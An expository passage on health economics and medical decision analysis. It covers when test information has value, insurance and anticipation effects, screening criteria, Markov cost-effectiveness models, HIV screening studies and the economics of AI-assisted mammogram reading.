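The zeros in the table are also based on the assumption that treating and not treating are the only options. Suppose the clinic instead repeats the test on the 585 people who tested positive. If the errors are independent, the probability of the condition is about 77% among those who test positive twice, well above the 33.3% threshold at B = 0.1. Treating only them gains about 7 QALYs, minus about 1 for the extra tests. The first test now has a small value because it identifies the people worth testing again. The programme as a whole still loses 14 QALYs, less than half of what it loses by treating everyone after one positive result.

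### Should doctors withhold tests because they overreact?

In *The madness of reduced medical diagnostics*, the pseudonymous blogger Dynomight used the theorem to criticize the common argument that scans find things that look dangerous, doctors cut them out, and patients would have been better off without the scan. Participants in the discussion thread *[Link] “The madness of reduced medical diagnostics” by Dynomight* report that Dynomight accepts money, time and the direct medical risks of a test as reasons not to run it, but not the harmful decisions that follow. On this reasoning, doctors who operate on people who don't need surgery should stop doing so, and they can stop without giving up the scan.

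There is plenty of evidence that doctors overreact to test results. In Memorial Sloan Kettering's *Helping Doctors "Do No Harm" by Addressing Medical Test Overuse*, the internist Deborah Korenstein describes a woman whose chest X-ray led to a series of further tests and the removal of a piece of her lung. She was left with severe hoarseness and gained nothing. Korenstein calls the case extreme. Morgenstern (2024), in *Overdiagnosis*, reports that doctors now order far more CT scans for blood clots in the lung and diagnose far more clots, yet deaths from them have not changed. He blames both false positives and overdiagnosis. Better use of pre-test probabilities would reduce the harm from false positives, but it wouldn't solve overdiagnosis. An overdiagnosed patient does have a clot, so a better estimate of whether it is there won't show that she didn't need treatment.

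Part of the overreaction comes from misjudging probability. Medical Xpress' *Doctors overestimate risk leading to over-diagnosis, overtreatment, study finds* (2021) reports on research by Daniel Morgan and colleagues into how practitioners estimate the chance of disease before and after a test. In the running example, a doctor who confuses sensitivity with predictive value thinks a positive result means a 90% chance of disease. At B = 0.1 she will treat every patient who tests positive and believe she is doing good. The theorem still holds for her in a sense, since she expects to gain from the information according to her own probabilities, but her patients do worse because those probabilities are wrong.

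An unreliable test can still add information, contrary to an objection in the thread that it adds none because a doctor can't tell a false positive from a true one. It moves the probability less than a reliable test does, and its value falls towards zero but not below it. The doctor doesn't have to be sure what the scan shows either, because *The Total Evidence Theorem for Probability Kinematics* (Graves, 1989) extends the result to evidence that is itself uncertain.

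The same critic also poses a dilemma. If doctors will biopsy anyone with a suspicious scan, the false positives have dangerous consequences. If they will biopsy only patients who also have symptoms, there is no reason to scan people without symptoms. The second point is right, but it shows only that scanning people without symptoms is worthless, and its cost wasted, under that rule. Doctors could instead require a more alarming scan before a biopsy for patients without symptoms than for those with them, and the scan would then have some value for both groups.

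Another objection is that interpreting data takes effort. The critic, who works with sensors in control systems, points out that some standard methods for combining measurements need computing time that grows with the square of the number of measurements, so at some point another weak measurement does more harm than good. That effort is a real cost and belongs in T with the others, but it doesn't show that the information itself has negative value.

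The strongest point against Dynomight is that doctors and patients may not be free to ignore a positive result. A commenter asks whether people are confusing informing someone who has discretion with feeding an input into a system that will respond automatically. The theorem doesn't apply if a hospital's protocol, the fear of a lawsuit or habit means that every positive leads to surgery. Another participant explains that a doctor who finds something and leaves it alone risks a lawsuit, while one who recommends a procedure and explains its risks is fairly safe. An individual doctor can hardly resist that pressure, which may be why the push for less testing has come from professional campaigns. The essay apparently concedes the point about lawsuits near its end.

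So whether it is wrong to withhold a test depends on what the person deciding can change. A patient who can refuse surgery has little to fear from the information, and several participants concluded that patients should accept the test, ask about base rates and refuse a treatment that doesn't make sense. They also worried about pressure from doctors, and about insurers who might later hold a refusal against the patient. Someone who sets screening policy for a million people can't count on patients to refuse. If she can't change how doctors respond to a positive result, she has to count their response among the test's effects, and at B = 0.1 she is right not to offer the test until their response changes. It would be better to change it, for example by requiring a second positive result before treatment.

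### When other people respond to the result

Information can also do harm when everyone is rational, if other people learn it too. The classic analysis is Hirshleifer's *The Private and Social Value of Information* (1971), and the best-known application is to insurance. Suppose that 10 people in a group of 1,000 will each need care costing $100,000, and nobody knows who they are. Insurance that covers the care then costs about $1,000 a person. If a free and perfect test publicly identifies the ten before anyone has bought a policy, no insurer will cover them for less than $100,000, and the other 990 no longer need cover.

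The total cost of care is $1 million with or without the test. But anyone who dislikes risk would rather pay $1,000 for certain than face a 1% chance of a $100,000 bill, so before the result is known, all 1,000 people would vote against the test. They might vote for it if it allowed treatment that saved more than the insurance they would lose was worth, but that gain is impossible when nothing can be done about a positive result.

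Keeping results private only partly solves the problem. People who know they will fall ill buy more insurance and those who know they will stay healthy buy less, so premiums rise. Buying insurance before taking the test avoids this, provided the insurer can't change the terms afterwards.

In a stranger example from Schwarz, a psychologist has worked out which of two boxes a person would take without any evidence, and has put $1 in that box. If the person chooses without evidence, she gets the dollar. If she first reads a note that names the right box with 90% reliability, she will follow it and get 90 cents on average. She is better off not reading the note, because the psychologist placed the money according to what she would do without it. Medicine has few cases like this, but the example shows that the theorem holds only if the state of the world is independent of the decision to look.

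### When knowing is itself a loss

The proof also assumes that information affects a person's welfare only through what she does with it. In Schwarz's counterexample, someone choosing between a crime novel and a biography first reads a plot summary that reveals the villain, which spoils the novel. Learning a diagnosis can also make a person worse off in itself, and by much more.

Huntington's disease is the best-studied case. It is an incurable inherited brain disorder that usually appears between the ages of 30 and 50 and leads to death about 20 years later. Each child of an affected parent has a 50% chance of inheriting the gene, and a blood test available since 1993 can show with certainty who has it. In *Optimal Expectations and Limited Medical Testing*, Oster, Shoulson and Dorsey (2013) found that few people at risk took the test before they had symptoms.

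Their data come from 1,001 people in the United States and Canada who joined an observational study untested. Over ten years about 7% took the test, and about 5% did so before showing any signs of the disease. Because the study excluded people who had already been tested, its participants could have been especially reluctant, but Oster and colleagues report similar rates among people at risk generally. The laboratory fee was only $200 to $300, perhaps double that with the consultations that most centres require. Many people paid it themselves although insurance would have covered it, probably to keep the result private. That suggests they were worried about Hirshleifer's problem, but they could avoid it by paying a few hundred dollars.

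The result would have been useful even without a cure. People who knew they carried the gene were more than twice as likely to retire as people who knew they didn't, and they made more changes to their finances and leisure. With a 50% risk and a perfect test, a small benefit to each carrier is enough to justify testing. If the test cost 0.002 QALY, as in the running example, better planning would only have to give each carrier 0.004 QALY, or about a day and a half of healthy life.

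Untested people were also very optimistic about their risk. Among those whose movement problems made investigators at least 99% sure they had the disease, the average person put their chance of having the gene at 52%, and 11% said they had no chance. Untested people mostly lived as if they knew they were healthy.

Oster and colleagues explain this with a model in which people get pleasure or distress from thinking about the future. A healthy life with the right plans is worth 1 and a sick life with the right plans is worth 0. A sick person who has planned for a healthy life loses a further Ω. Anticipation counts for a fraction δ of the real thing. An untested person can believe whatever she likes, but has to act accordingly. For someone with risk *p* who would otherwise live as if healthy, the value of a test that costs C is

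*p* × (Ω − δ) − C

The test keeps her from making the wrong plans if she is sick, which is worth *p* × Ω on average. But if she is sick, it also takes away the hope she would have had without it, an average loss of *p* × δ. Suppose her risk is 50% and Ω is 0.4 (the values of Ω and δ here are invented). If δ is 0.3, a free test is worth 0.05. If δ is 0.5, it is worth −0.05, and she should refuse it even though it is free and perfectly accurate.

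If Ω is greater than δ, the model implies that the value of the test rises with *p* over this range, which fits the finding that people with the clearest signs of the disease were the most likely to take it. The model also explains why beliefs are biased in one direction. In a standard model without anticipation, high enough hidden costs could explain why few people take the test, but people would have no reason to deceive themselves about their risk.

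The model's implication that the untested people were right to avoid the test is less clear. "Choosing" a belief is hard to tell apart from denial, and a person in denial has not weighed her retirement plans against her peace of mind. People in the study also decided for themselves whether to be tested, so some of the differences in behaviour between the groups may have existed before testing. Still, the low uptake is good evidence that many people at risk don't want the test, and supporters of a policy that pressed it on them would need to show that these people would gain more from being able to plan than they would lose by giving up hope.

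One could keep the theorem true by counting lost hope as a cost of the test, just as computing time is counted in T. This is harmless as long as somebody then measures that cost, but evaluations of screening often leave lost hope out.

### The rule that there must be a treatment

Wilson and Jungner (1968), in *Principles and Practice of Screening for Disease*, a report for the World Health Organization, listed ten principles that health planners still use. One is that there should be an accepted treatment, and they call the ability to treat the condition "perhaps the most important" criterion. Their reason, which Huntington's disease illustrates, is that telling people about a condition gives them no advantage and may harm them if earlier treatment has not been shown to help. Another principle requires facilities for diagnosis and treatment to be available, since B is zero for a patient who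 can't get the treatment, however well it works elsewhere.

They also pointed out that a drug may work very well in people with symptoms and still give no reason to look for the disease earlier. B therefore has to measure the gain from treating now rather than when the person would have gone to the doctor anyway. Their example is lung cancer, for which at least one survey had found that patients whose tumours showed up on mass X-rays lived little longer than patients who came in with symptoms.

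But "accepted" is a weaker standard than "effective", as Wilson and Jungner knew. They thought it reasonable to look for people with established diabetes because doctors already agreed that such people should be treated, but they admitted that nobody knew whether early treatment changed the outcome. By the arithmetic above, acceptance isn't enough, because a universally accepted treatment can still have a B of zero. They proposed running randomized trials quickly. Once doctors regard early treatment as normal, it becomes unethical to withhold it from a control group, and the size of B may never be known.

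Requiring a treatment is too strict as an absolute rule, because a result can be useful in other ways. Wilson and Jungner's own preface mentions finding people with an infectious disease so that they don't pass it on. Mass chest X-rays for tuberculosis began mainly for that purpose, and prolonging the patient's life was a secondary aim. A diagnosis can also help people plan their work, money and care, or decide whether to have children. And it can bring them into trials, where most of the benefit may go to future patients.

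The formula used for treatment also applies to these benefits. Suppose the test in the running example detects an untreatable condition, and a diagnosis helps people with the condition to plan but has no effect on people without it. To justify the test, planning then has to be worth 0.002/0.009, or 0.22 QALY, to each person correctly diagnosed, which is about 81 days of healthy life. If the worry from a false alarm causes a loss of 0.01 QALY, the figure rises to 0.28. For Huntington's disease, the required benefit was a day and a half of healthy life. Planning can justify testing an adult who has a 50% risk and asks for the test, but it will seldom justify screening a population in which 1% have the condition.

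### Three conditions that became treatable

Spinal muscular atrophy shows how quickly a test's value can change. The disease destroys the nerve cells that control movement and affects roughly one baby in 10,000. Most babies with the severe form used to die or need permanent ventilation before the age of two. In December 2016 the US Food and Drug Administration approved nusinersen, the first drug for the disease. In the main trial, the infants already had symptoms. About half of those given the drug gained some motor skills, but few learned to sit without support. In a separate trial, NURTURE, 25 infants received the drug before they had symptoms. At around the age of three, all were alive without permanent ventilation, and 22 could walk on their own.

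NURTURE had no control group, and some of its infants would have had a milder form of the disease. But babies with the severe form almost never walk without treatment, so selection can't explain most of the difference. The gain from early treatment, which Wilson and Jungner asked for, is very large. The test is also very specific because it looks for a missing stretch of a gene. In 2018 the US government added the disease to its recommended panel for newborn screening. Screening had been useful even before the drug was approved. A pilot programme in Taiwan began testing newborns in 2014, and some of the affected babies entered trials.

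Antibodies in the blood can reveal type 1 diabetes years before a child needs insulin, and most children with two or more kinds of antibody will develop the clinical disease within ten years. For decades doctors could do nothing to slow this down. Then a trial of teplizumab in 76 relatives of patients found that the drug delayed clinical diabetes by a median of about two years, and the Food and Drug Administration approved it in November 2022. Screening relatives before a treatment existed helped to produce one, because the researchers found the trial's participants through a screening programme.

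The drug delays diabetes by two years but doesn't cure it. If a year with clinical diabetes has a weight of 0.9 (an invented figure), the delay is worth about 0.2 QALY, which would be too little to act on after a single positive in the running example. Repeating the antibody test removes many of the false positives, so fewer healthy children would get the drug. Screening also has a benefit without the drug. Many children are diagnosed only when they arrive in hospital with ketoacidosis, a dangerous build-up of acid in the blood. Families who know the risk can watch for thirst and weight loss, and in screening studies far fewer children have had ketoacidosis at diagnosis. Some of that difference may be because families who volunteer for screening are already more attentive.

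Blood tests for Alzheimer's disease have improved faster than its treatment. In May 2025 the Food and Drug Administration cleared the first one, for people aged 55 or over who already have signs of the disease. In the study behind the decision, about 92% of people with a positive result had amyloid plaques, the protein deposits typical of Alzheimer's, according to a brain scan or spinal fluid test. The study's patients had memory problems, and many of them had plaques. The figure would be lower in people less likely to have plaques.

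For people with mild symptoms, a positive result can lead to treatment with lecanemab or donanemab, which remove the plaques. In its main trial, lecanemab slowed decline by 27% over 18 months, or less than half a point on an 18-point scale, and about one patient in eight had brain swelling on a scan. B is therefore small and H is sizable. A negative result may help some patients more, since the doctor can then look for another cause of their memory loss.

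People without symptoms have less reason to take the test than people at risk of Huntington's disease have to take theirs. Many older people with plaques die without developing dementia, so a positive result can distress them without telling them what to plan for. The 2025 clearance did not cover people without symptoms, but researchers have used blood tests to find those with plaques for trials of both drugs, to measure whether early treatment helps.

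## How do Markov models weigh lifetime benefit against cost?

Most screening programmes repeat their test. Britain's National Health Service (NHS) invites women for breast screening every three years from age 50 until they turn 71. If one mammogram misses a tumour, the next may find it, or the woman may notice a lump first. The added benefit of each test therefore depends on when the others take place, so formulas for a single test and a single decision can't show how often to test.

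### From a tree to a set of states

A decision tree has a branch for everything that can happen after a choice. For a single test, Snowsill's *Modelling the cost-effectiveness of diagnostic tests* recommends splitting patients first by whether they have the disease and then by test result, which gives four branches. This works well if a patient's future depends only on which of these branches she is on. With 20 yearly tests, there are over a million possible sequences of positive and negative results, even before the tree accounts for the year the disease began.

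A Markov model is much smaller because it records only which state people are in, not how they got there. The analyst lists the states, chooses a cycle length (often a year), and sets the probability of moving from each state to each of the others during one cycle. These probabilities form the transition matrix. Each state also has a quality weight and a yearly cost. A cohort model tracks the share of a group in each state rather than following individuals. Zhang, Wang and colleagues, in *A Systematic Review of the Methods and Quality of Economic Evaluations*, found 17 evaluations of AI-assisted cancer screening or diagnosis published by the end of 2024, and Markov cohort models were the most common type.

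In this invented example, a disease has a preclinical state with no symptoms, when treatment works well, and a clinical state, when it is too late for treatment. The example ignores deaths from other causes.

| State this year | Where people are next year | Quality weight |
|---|---|---|
| Well | 99% well, 1% preclinical | 1 |
| Preclinical | 75% preclinical, 25% clinical | 1 |
| Clinical | 80% clinical, 20% dead | 0.4 |
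| Treated early | 92.5% treated, 7.5% clinical | 0.84 |
| Dead | 100% dead | 0 |

If 1,000 people have just entered the preclinical state and are never tested, they accumulate 1,000 QALYs in the first year. In the second year, 750 are still preclinical and 250 are ill, which adds 750 + 250 × 0.4 = 850 QALYs. In the third year, about 562 are preclinical, 388 are ill and 50 have died, which adds about 718 QALYs. By the time everyone has died, the total is 6,000 QALYs, or 6.0 per person.

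Because the matrix is so simple, we can calculate the average stay in each state directly. If a quarter of people leave a state each year, the average stay is 1/0.25, or 4 years. An untreated case spends an average of 4 years in the preclinical state and 5 in the clinical state, for a total of 4 + 5 × 0.4 = 6.0 QALYs. Someone treated early spends an average of 13.3 years in the treated state, worth 11.2 QALYs, and has 2.0 more after relapsing, for a total of 13.2. Finding a case early therefore gains 7.2 QALYs.

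In the calculation, people change state only at the end of each year, but in reality they do so throughout it. The half-cycle correction adjusts for this by averaging the number of people in each state at the start and end of each cycle. Here it lowers the two totals to 5.5 and 12.8 but hardly changes the gain, which becomes 7.3. Zhang and colleagues report that the evaluations they reviewed tended to omit it. Omitting it matters more when cycles are long or when the strategies move people between states at very different times.

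Analysts also discount future costs and QALYs, counting them for less the later they occur. At the 3.5% a year used in British evaluations, a QALY gained 20 years from now counts for about half of one gained today. Discounting makes screening look less worthwhile because its costs come now and most of its benefits come much later. In the example, discounting at 3.5% reduces the gain from finding a case early from 7.2 to 3.9 QALYs. The figures below are undiscounted unless stated otherwise.

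### Testing every year or every two years

Suppose a programme covers 1,000 people, 10 of whom enter the preclinical state each year. The test has a sensitivity of 0.7 and costs $300, including follow-up for false positives. Treating a case costs the same whether doctors find it early or late.

With yearly tests, someone who becomes preclinical just before a test has a 70% chance of being found at once. If the test misses her, she has a 75% chance of still being preclinical a year later, when the next test again has a 70% chance of finding her. Each further round is therefore 0.3 × 0.75, or 0.225, times as likely to find her as the one before, and the chances add up to 0.7/(1 − 0.225), or about 90%.

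With a test every two years, a missed case can be caught at the next test only if it stays preclinical for two years. Screening eventually catches 0.7/(1 − 0.3 × 0.75²), or 84%, of people who enter just before a test. But half of the entrants arrive a year earlier, and a quarter of those progress before their first test, so screening catches only 63% of them. The average across both groups is 74%.

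| Strategy | Cost per year | Cases caught early | QALYs gained | Cost per QALY compared with no testing | Cost per extra QALY compared with the row above |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No testing | $0 | 0 | 0 | | |
| Every two years | $150,000 | 7.4 | 53.1 | $2,800 | $2,800 |
| Every year | $300,000 | 9.0 | 65.0 | $4,600 | $12,500 |

The decision to test more often should depend on the incremental ratio, which is the extra cost per extra QALY. Testing every two years gains 53 QALYs for $150,000. Testing yearly costs another $150,000 and gains only 12 more, at $12,500 each. The average for yearly testing is just $4,600 per QALY because it includes the first 53. If the health service can buy QALYs elsewhere for $10,000 each, spending the extra $150,000 there would gain 15.

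Leaving out a cheaper option can also make the first step look better than it is. Testing every three years would catch 62% of cases for $100,000. Compared with that, testing every two years costs $5,800 per extra QALY instead of $2,800.

### When the past matters

In the example, everyone in the preclinical state has the same 25% chance of progressing, whether they entered it last month or ten years ago. All simple Markov models make this memoryless assumption. It is often false, but it is convenient because finding a case then gains 7.2 QALYs no matter when the case is found.

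Suppose that half of all cases progress at 50% a year and half at 16.7%, so that the average time in the preclinical state is still four years. The longer people remain preclinical, the more likely they are to be slow cases, so their chance of progressing falls over time. Testing every two years catches 57% of fast cases, while yearly testing catches 82%. If treatment works equally well for both kinds, fast cases also gain more from it, because they would have become ill sooner. Moving from two-yearly to yearly testing then costs about $10,000 per extra QALY. The memoryless model's estimate was a quarter higher, even though it used the same average preclinical time.

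Splitting the preclinical state in two solves the problem in this case. If risk depends on time since an event, analysts use tunnel states, which a person can occupy for only one cycle. For example, "first year after surgery" leads to "second year after surgery", and each has its own risk of relapse. The number of states grows quickly if several parts of the history matter, such as age, past test results and time since treatment.

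Microsimulation instead creates people one at a time, gives each a history, and draws random numbers to decide what happens to them. Discrete event simulation is similar but draws the time until each event, so it doesn't need fixed cycles. Snowsill recommends discrete event simulation for screening people without symptoms, because the disease develops while the health service is trying to detect it. Both methods need many simulated people to average out chance, and their results are harder to check by hand than a cohort model's.

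### Comparing several strategies

The incremental cost-effectiveness ratio (ICER) is a strategy's extra cost divided by its extra QALYs, compared with the next less costly strategy after dominated strategies are excluded. A strategy is dominated if another one costs less and gains at least as many QALYs.

It also excludes any strategy that gains fewer QALYs than a mixture of two others would for the same money, which is called extended dominance. Suppose a better test in the example has a sensitivity of 0.9 and costs $500. Used every two years, it gains 60.1 QALYs for $250,000. For the same money, the programme could gain 61.0 QALYs by giving the old test yearly to two-thirds of the people and every two years to the rest, so the better test is not worth buying at $500.

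In *Economic evaluation of artificial intelligence for cancer detection*, Hill and Roadevin (2026) compare four ways of reading mammograms in the NHS programme, where two radiologists currently read each one. They take the AI's accuracy from a large Swedish trial and simulate women from age 50. The differences below are per woman invited, over her lifetime.

| Who reads the mammogram | Change in QALYs | Change in cost |
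|---|---|---|
| AI alone | +0.00009 | −£160 |
| One radiologist and AI | +0.00019 | −£31 |
| Two radiologists (current practice) | 0 | £0 |
| Two radiologists and AI | +0.00023 | +£73 |

Adding AI to two radiologists gains the most QALYs, and Hill and Roadevin give its ICER as £317,423 compared with current practice. But both of the cheaper strategies dominate current practice, so the proper comparison is with one radiologist and AI. Compared with that strategy, the third reader adds 0.00004 QALY, or about 21 minutes of healthy life, for £104, which is roughly £2.6 million per QALY on these rounded figures.

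Ratios are awkward when a strategy saves money, because a negative ICER can mean that it is cheaper and better or dearer and worse. Net monetary benefit avoids this by converting QALYs into money at the most the health service will pay for one:

net monetary benefit = spending threshold × QALYs − cost

The best strategy is the one with the highest value. In the two-interval example, at a threshold of $10,000 per QALY, testing every two years has a value of $381,000 a year, compared with $350,000 a year for yearly testing. At $50,000 per QALY, yearly testing has the higher value, at $2.95 million compared with $2.50 million. The two strategies have equal value when the threshold equals the ICER of $12,500 per QALY.

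A health service with a fixed budget has to give up other care to fund new screening, so the threshold is meant to reflect what else the money could do. Britain's National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE) used a range of £20,000 to £30,000 per QALY for many years. It raised the range to £25,000 to £35,000 in April 2026 after a government decision, and expects to approve three to five more medicines a year as a result (NICE, 2026). According to NICE, the new range applied at first only to technology appraisals, which mostly assess medicines, while it waited for the government to decide whether to extend the range to other guidance. The United States has no official threshold, but researchers there commonly use $50,000 or $100,000 per QALY.

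### Uncertain inputs

A model's output can look more certain than the numbers behind it. The simplest check is one-way sensitivity analysis, which changes one input at a time. For the two-interval example it gives these ratios:

| Change | Every two years, compared with no testing | Every year, compared with every two years |
|---|---|---|
| None | $2,800 | $12,500 |
| Sensitivity 0.9 | $2,500 | $15,000 |
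| Test costs $600 | $5,700 | $25,000 |
| Discounting at 3.5% | $5,200 | $23,000 |
| 50% progress each year | $2,900 | $6,400 |
| 10% progress each year | $14,200 | $155,000 |

How fast the disease progresses matters far more than anything else in the table. If only 10% of cases progress each year, a test every two years catches most of them anyway, and an untreated patient has 12 QALYs left, so finding the disease early gains only 1.2 QALYs. Researchers can't observe the rate of progression directly because doctors treat the cases they find, so researchers infer it from how many cases turn up at each round of screening and how many appear between rounds.

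In a probabilistic sensitivity analysis, the analyst gives every input a range of plausible values, draws a value for each, and reruns the model, often thousands of times, to find the share of runs in which each strategy comes out best. Hill and Roadevin did 2,000 runs with 100,000 simulated women in each. AI alone had the highest net monetary benefit in every run at £20,000 per QALY, even though they couldn't tell whether it improved health. The 95% interval for its health effect ran from a loss of 0.00077 QALY to a gain of 0.00094. At £20,000 per QALY, the largest loss in that interval is worth about £15 per woman, much less than the saving of £160.

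A decision can be clear even when its inputs are uncertain. To judge whether more research is worthwhile, analysts calculate the expected value of perfect information, which is the expected benefit of a study that would reveal the true inputs.

Suppose that a health service will pay up to $20,000 per QALY, and that finding a case early is equally likely to gain 3.2 or 11.2 QALYs. The average is still 7.2, so yearly testing is the best choice without further information. That choice is right if the true gain is 11.2, but if it is 3.2, yearly testing is about $43,500 a year worse than testing every two years. Perfect information would avoid this loss half the time, so it is worth about $21,800 a year per 1,000 people. For a programme covering a million people, that is nearly $22 million a year, which is the most that any study of this question could be worth. Analysts can also repeat the calculation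 for one input at a time to show which inputs researchers should measure.

Both methods cover only the uncertainty that the analyst has put into the model. If the model has no state for tumours that never progress, running it more times won't show how those tumours would affect the results.

### HIV screening

In 2005, about 280,000 Americans had HIV without knowing it. By then, combinations of antiretroviral drugs could keep infected people alive for many years, and two groups published models of what wider testing would achieve.

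In *Cost-Effectiveness of Screening for HIV*, Sanders and colleagues (2005) built a Markov model with states based on the amount of virus in the blood and the count of CD4 cells, the immune cells that HIV destroys. They compared a single voluntary test with waiting for symptoms. The patients had an average age of 43, and 1% had an undiagnosed infection. Treatment began when the CD4 count fell to 350 per cubic millimetre. Screening cost $194 and added 4.70 quality-adjusted days per person, or $15,078 per QALY.

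The weighted gain averaged less than five days per person because 99% of those screened were not infected. Without weighting, the gain was 5.48 days per person screened, or about a year and a half per infected person.

Much of the value came from protecting other people. According to *Expanded HIV Testing* (Whitten, 2005), the model assumed that earlier detection would reduce transmission by 20%, because people who know they are infected take more care and treatment makes them less infectious. The cost rises to $41,736 per QALY without this effect. When the effect is included, a single test costs less than $50,000 per QALY as long as more than 0.05% of people have an undiagnosed infection. The case for testing low-risk groups therefore depends heavily on an assumption about behaviour, and Sanders and colleagues report that their results were sensitive to it.

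*Expanded Screening for HIV in the United States* (Paltiel et al., 2005) simulated screening in three populations at several testing intervals. Its cost-effectiveness ratios, in dollars per QALY, rise each time the interval shortens, as in the invented example.

| Undiagnosed infections | New infections per year | One test | Every five years | Every three years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3% | 1.2% | $36,000 | $50,000 | $63,000 |
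| 1% | 0.12% | $38,000 | $71,000 | $85,000 |
| 0.1% | 0.01% | $113,000 | | |

The first two rows show that prevalence and incidence matter for different decisions. A single test finds existing infections and costs nearly the same per QALY at a prevalence of 1% as at 3%. Repeat tests mostly find new infections, so they are much better value where infection spreads quickly.

Paltiel and colleagues conclude that HIV testing every three to five years is justified in all but the lowest-risk populations. That conclusion requires a threshold well above $50,000 per QALY, because at $50,000 only a single test qualifies in the middle group. They justify a higher threshold by comparing HIV testing with screening that Americans already pay for. Whitten lists yearly mammograms for women aged 50 to 69 at $57,500 per QALY and a programme of colon cancer tests at $57,700. The comparison shows that HIV testing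 is consistent with other policies, but not that any of them is good value.

New York State cited the two studies when it urged doctors to make HIV testing routine. In 2006, the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention recommended routine testing for patients aged 13 to 64. In Patient Care's *Routine HIV Screening Called Cost Effective*, David Paltiel warned that there was "no point searching for needles in haystacks" only to throw them back, and called on governments to pay for the care of people diagnosed through testing.

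### AI-assisted mammograms

Andersen, Kunst and Richman (2026), in *Long-Term Outcomes and Cost-Effectiveness of Artificial Intelligence for Breast Cancer Screening*, reached a much less favourable result than Hill and Roadevin did. Their microsimulation follows American women who have a mammogram every two years from age 40 to 74, with and without an AI product called Saige-Dx. Most of the inputs came from cancer registries and a national screening database, and the estimates of the AI's accuracy came from published studies.

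Per 1,000 women over a lifetime, AI reduced false negatives by 2.1, false positives by 49, advanced cancers by 0.33 and deaths from breast cancer by 0.13. It added 3.09 QALYs in total, or about one quality-adjusted day per woman, at an extra cost of $936,430. The incremental cost-effectiveness ratio (ICER) was $303,279 per QALY, and AI failed to meet a threshold of $100,000 per QALY in 98% of simulations.

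AI made fewer errors of both kinds but was still poor value, mainly because of ductal carcinoma in situ (DCIS), abnormal cells that are still confined to the milk ducts. Many cases never become invasive cancer, but doctors usually treat them all. AuntMinnie's *Study finds AI not cost-effective for breast cancer screening* reports that AI increased diagnoses of DCIS by 21%, and that the cost of these diagnoses kept AI's cost per QALY above the threshold whatever the price of AI. Even at $5, AI was cost-effective in only 36% of simulations. At $100,000 per QALY, 3.09 QALYs are worth $309,000, so the other costs that came with AI must have exceeded that amount.

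By the study's own analysis, a discount would not be enough to make AI cost-effective, although the abstract's phrase "not cost-effective at current pricing" suggests that it would help. The AI would have to find fewer harmless lesions, or doctors would have to treat fewer of them.

The British and American results differ partly because most of the savings in the British model come from replacing radiologists, while the American model adds AI to the reading that already takes place. When Hill and Roadevin added AI to existing readers, they also found a cost of over £300,000 per QALY. Another reason is that their model has little extra DCIS. One radiologist with AI found 1,333 cases per 100,000 women, compared with 1,295 under current practice, and AI alone found slightly fewer. The value of AI therefore depends most on whether it finds more harmless disease, which accuracy studies don't show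 because they count harmless DCIS as a true positive.

### Could the models be simpler?

In *Cost-Effectiveness Modeling of Test and Treat Strategies*, a 2025 conference abstract, Johal, Andrade and Warren argue that the usual models of tests that select patients for a particular drug are needlessly complex. They claim that all an analyst needs to know about the test is its cost and the share of people who test positive. Two of the three authors work for AstraZeneca, a drug company with an interest in simpler submissions, but the algebra is sound.

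It works because people who test negative receive the same care as they would have without the test, so they drop out of the comparison. What remains is

ICER = (cost of the test + share positive × extra cost of treatment) / (share positive × QALYs gained per person treated)

The QALYs gained per person treated are an average over true and false positives. A drug trial measures this average directly if it selected its patients with the same test. In the running example of a single test, 5.85% of people test positive, and treating them gains an average of 0.112 QALY each. Multiplying the two gives about 65 QALYs per 10,000 people, the same as before, without using sensitivity, specificity or prevalence.

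The average holds only for the population that produced it. If the same test is used where one person in 1,000 has the condition, testing 10,000 people gives 9 true positives and about 500 false ones, and treating them all loses 16 QALYs. The short formula instead predicts a gain of 57 QALYs, because the share who test positive barely changes, at 5.1%. The formula also fails if the alternative to testing is to treat everyone, or if a later test can find the cases that this one missed, because negative results then affect outcomes too.

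Snowsill instead advises including true disease status in the model and letting it determine both the test result and the course of the illness. He makes an exception when a trial has followed patients from the test through to their health outcomes, which is also when the case for the short formula is strongest. The full model is hard to avoid when screening is repeated.

### Objections to QALYs

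All of these results depend on adding up QALYs, and many people object to that. The most serious objection is that it discriminates against disabled people. Suppose screening finds the same tumour in two people and treatment gives each ten more years. If one has a disability with a weight of 0.6, her ten years count as 6 QALYs and the other person's count as 10. Partly because of this concern, the Affordable Care Act of 2010 bars Medicare, the US health insurance programme for older people, from using a cost-per-QALY threshold to decide what it covers.

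One reply is to give every added year of life the same weight, regardless of the person's health. This removes the discrimination, but it treats a drug that adds ten years in severe pain as equal to one that adds ten healthy years. Some analysts report both figures and let decision-makers choose. Another reply is to use disabled people's own ratings of their lives, which are often higher than the public's. That raises the value of extending their lives but lowers the value of preventing the disability. If the weight is 0.9 instead of 0.6, screening gains 0.1 QALY instead of 0.4 for each year of disability it prevents.

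QALYs are also a poor measure of brief experiences. Snowsill calculates that an hour-long test that people rate as worse than death would reduce a patient's QALYs by at most 0.00032, worth about $16 at $50,000 per QALY, but few people would take such a test for $16. He suggests asking patients what they would pay to avoid it and reporting the answer next to the QALYs, although most policymakers don't accept willingness to pay as a measure.

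Small losses in quality of life can matter when millions of people are tested. The ASCO Post describes a comparison of mammography models in which starting screening at age 40 instead of 50 cost $55,100 per QALY. The cost rose to $96,200 once the models included the short-term effects of screening and of positive results on quality of life. Many evaluations leave these effects out. Snowsill notes that analysts typically assume that doctors quickly correct a false positive and that it causes no loss of QALYs. He considers this doubtful when a disease is rare or its treatment is dangerous.

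Another objection is that total QALYs don't reflect how benefits are distributed. Ten QALYs count the same whether ten people gain a year each or 3,650 people gain a day each, and whether those people are well off or very ill. Health services can adjust for this when they set the threshold. NICE accepts higher prices for treatments of the most severe diseases, and for very rare ones its threshold is £100,000 to £300,000 per QALY. These adjustments are political choices about fairness, and QALYs show how much extra the service pays for them. Without QALYs, a service would still have to choose between a scanner and a cancer drug, but it would be harder to see which patients had lost out.

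## When should the next test be done?

The screening programmes compared so far test everyone at fixed intervals. A woman who has had six clear mammograms is next invited on the same date as a woman of the same age who has never been screened, although the first woman is less likely to have a tumour. Analysts could compare schedules that depend on past results, but there are too many to try one at a time. Suppose a doctor chooses each year between testing, which gives a positive or negative result, and waiting, during which symptoms either appear or don't. There are then 8 possible plans for two years, 128 for three and more than two billion for five. Modelling the choice as a decision process lets analysts find the best plan without listing them all.

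### Hidden states and beliefs

A Markov decision process is a Markov model with a choice in every period. The doctor sees which state the patient is in and picks an action. The state and the action determine the reward for that period, usually in QALYs, and the chance of moving to each of the other states. A policy is a rule that gives an action for every state and period. Solving the model means finding the policy with the highest expected total reward.

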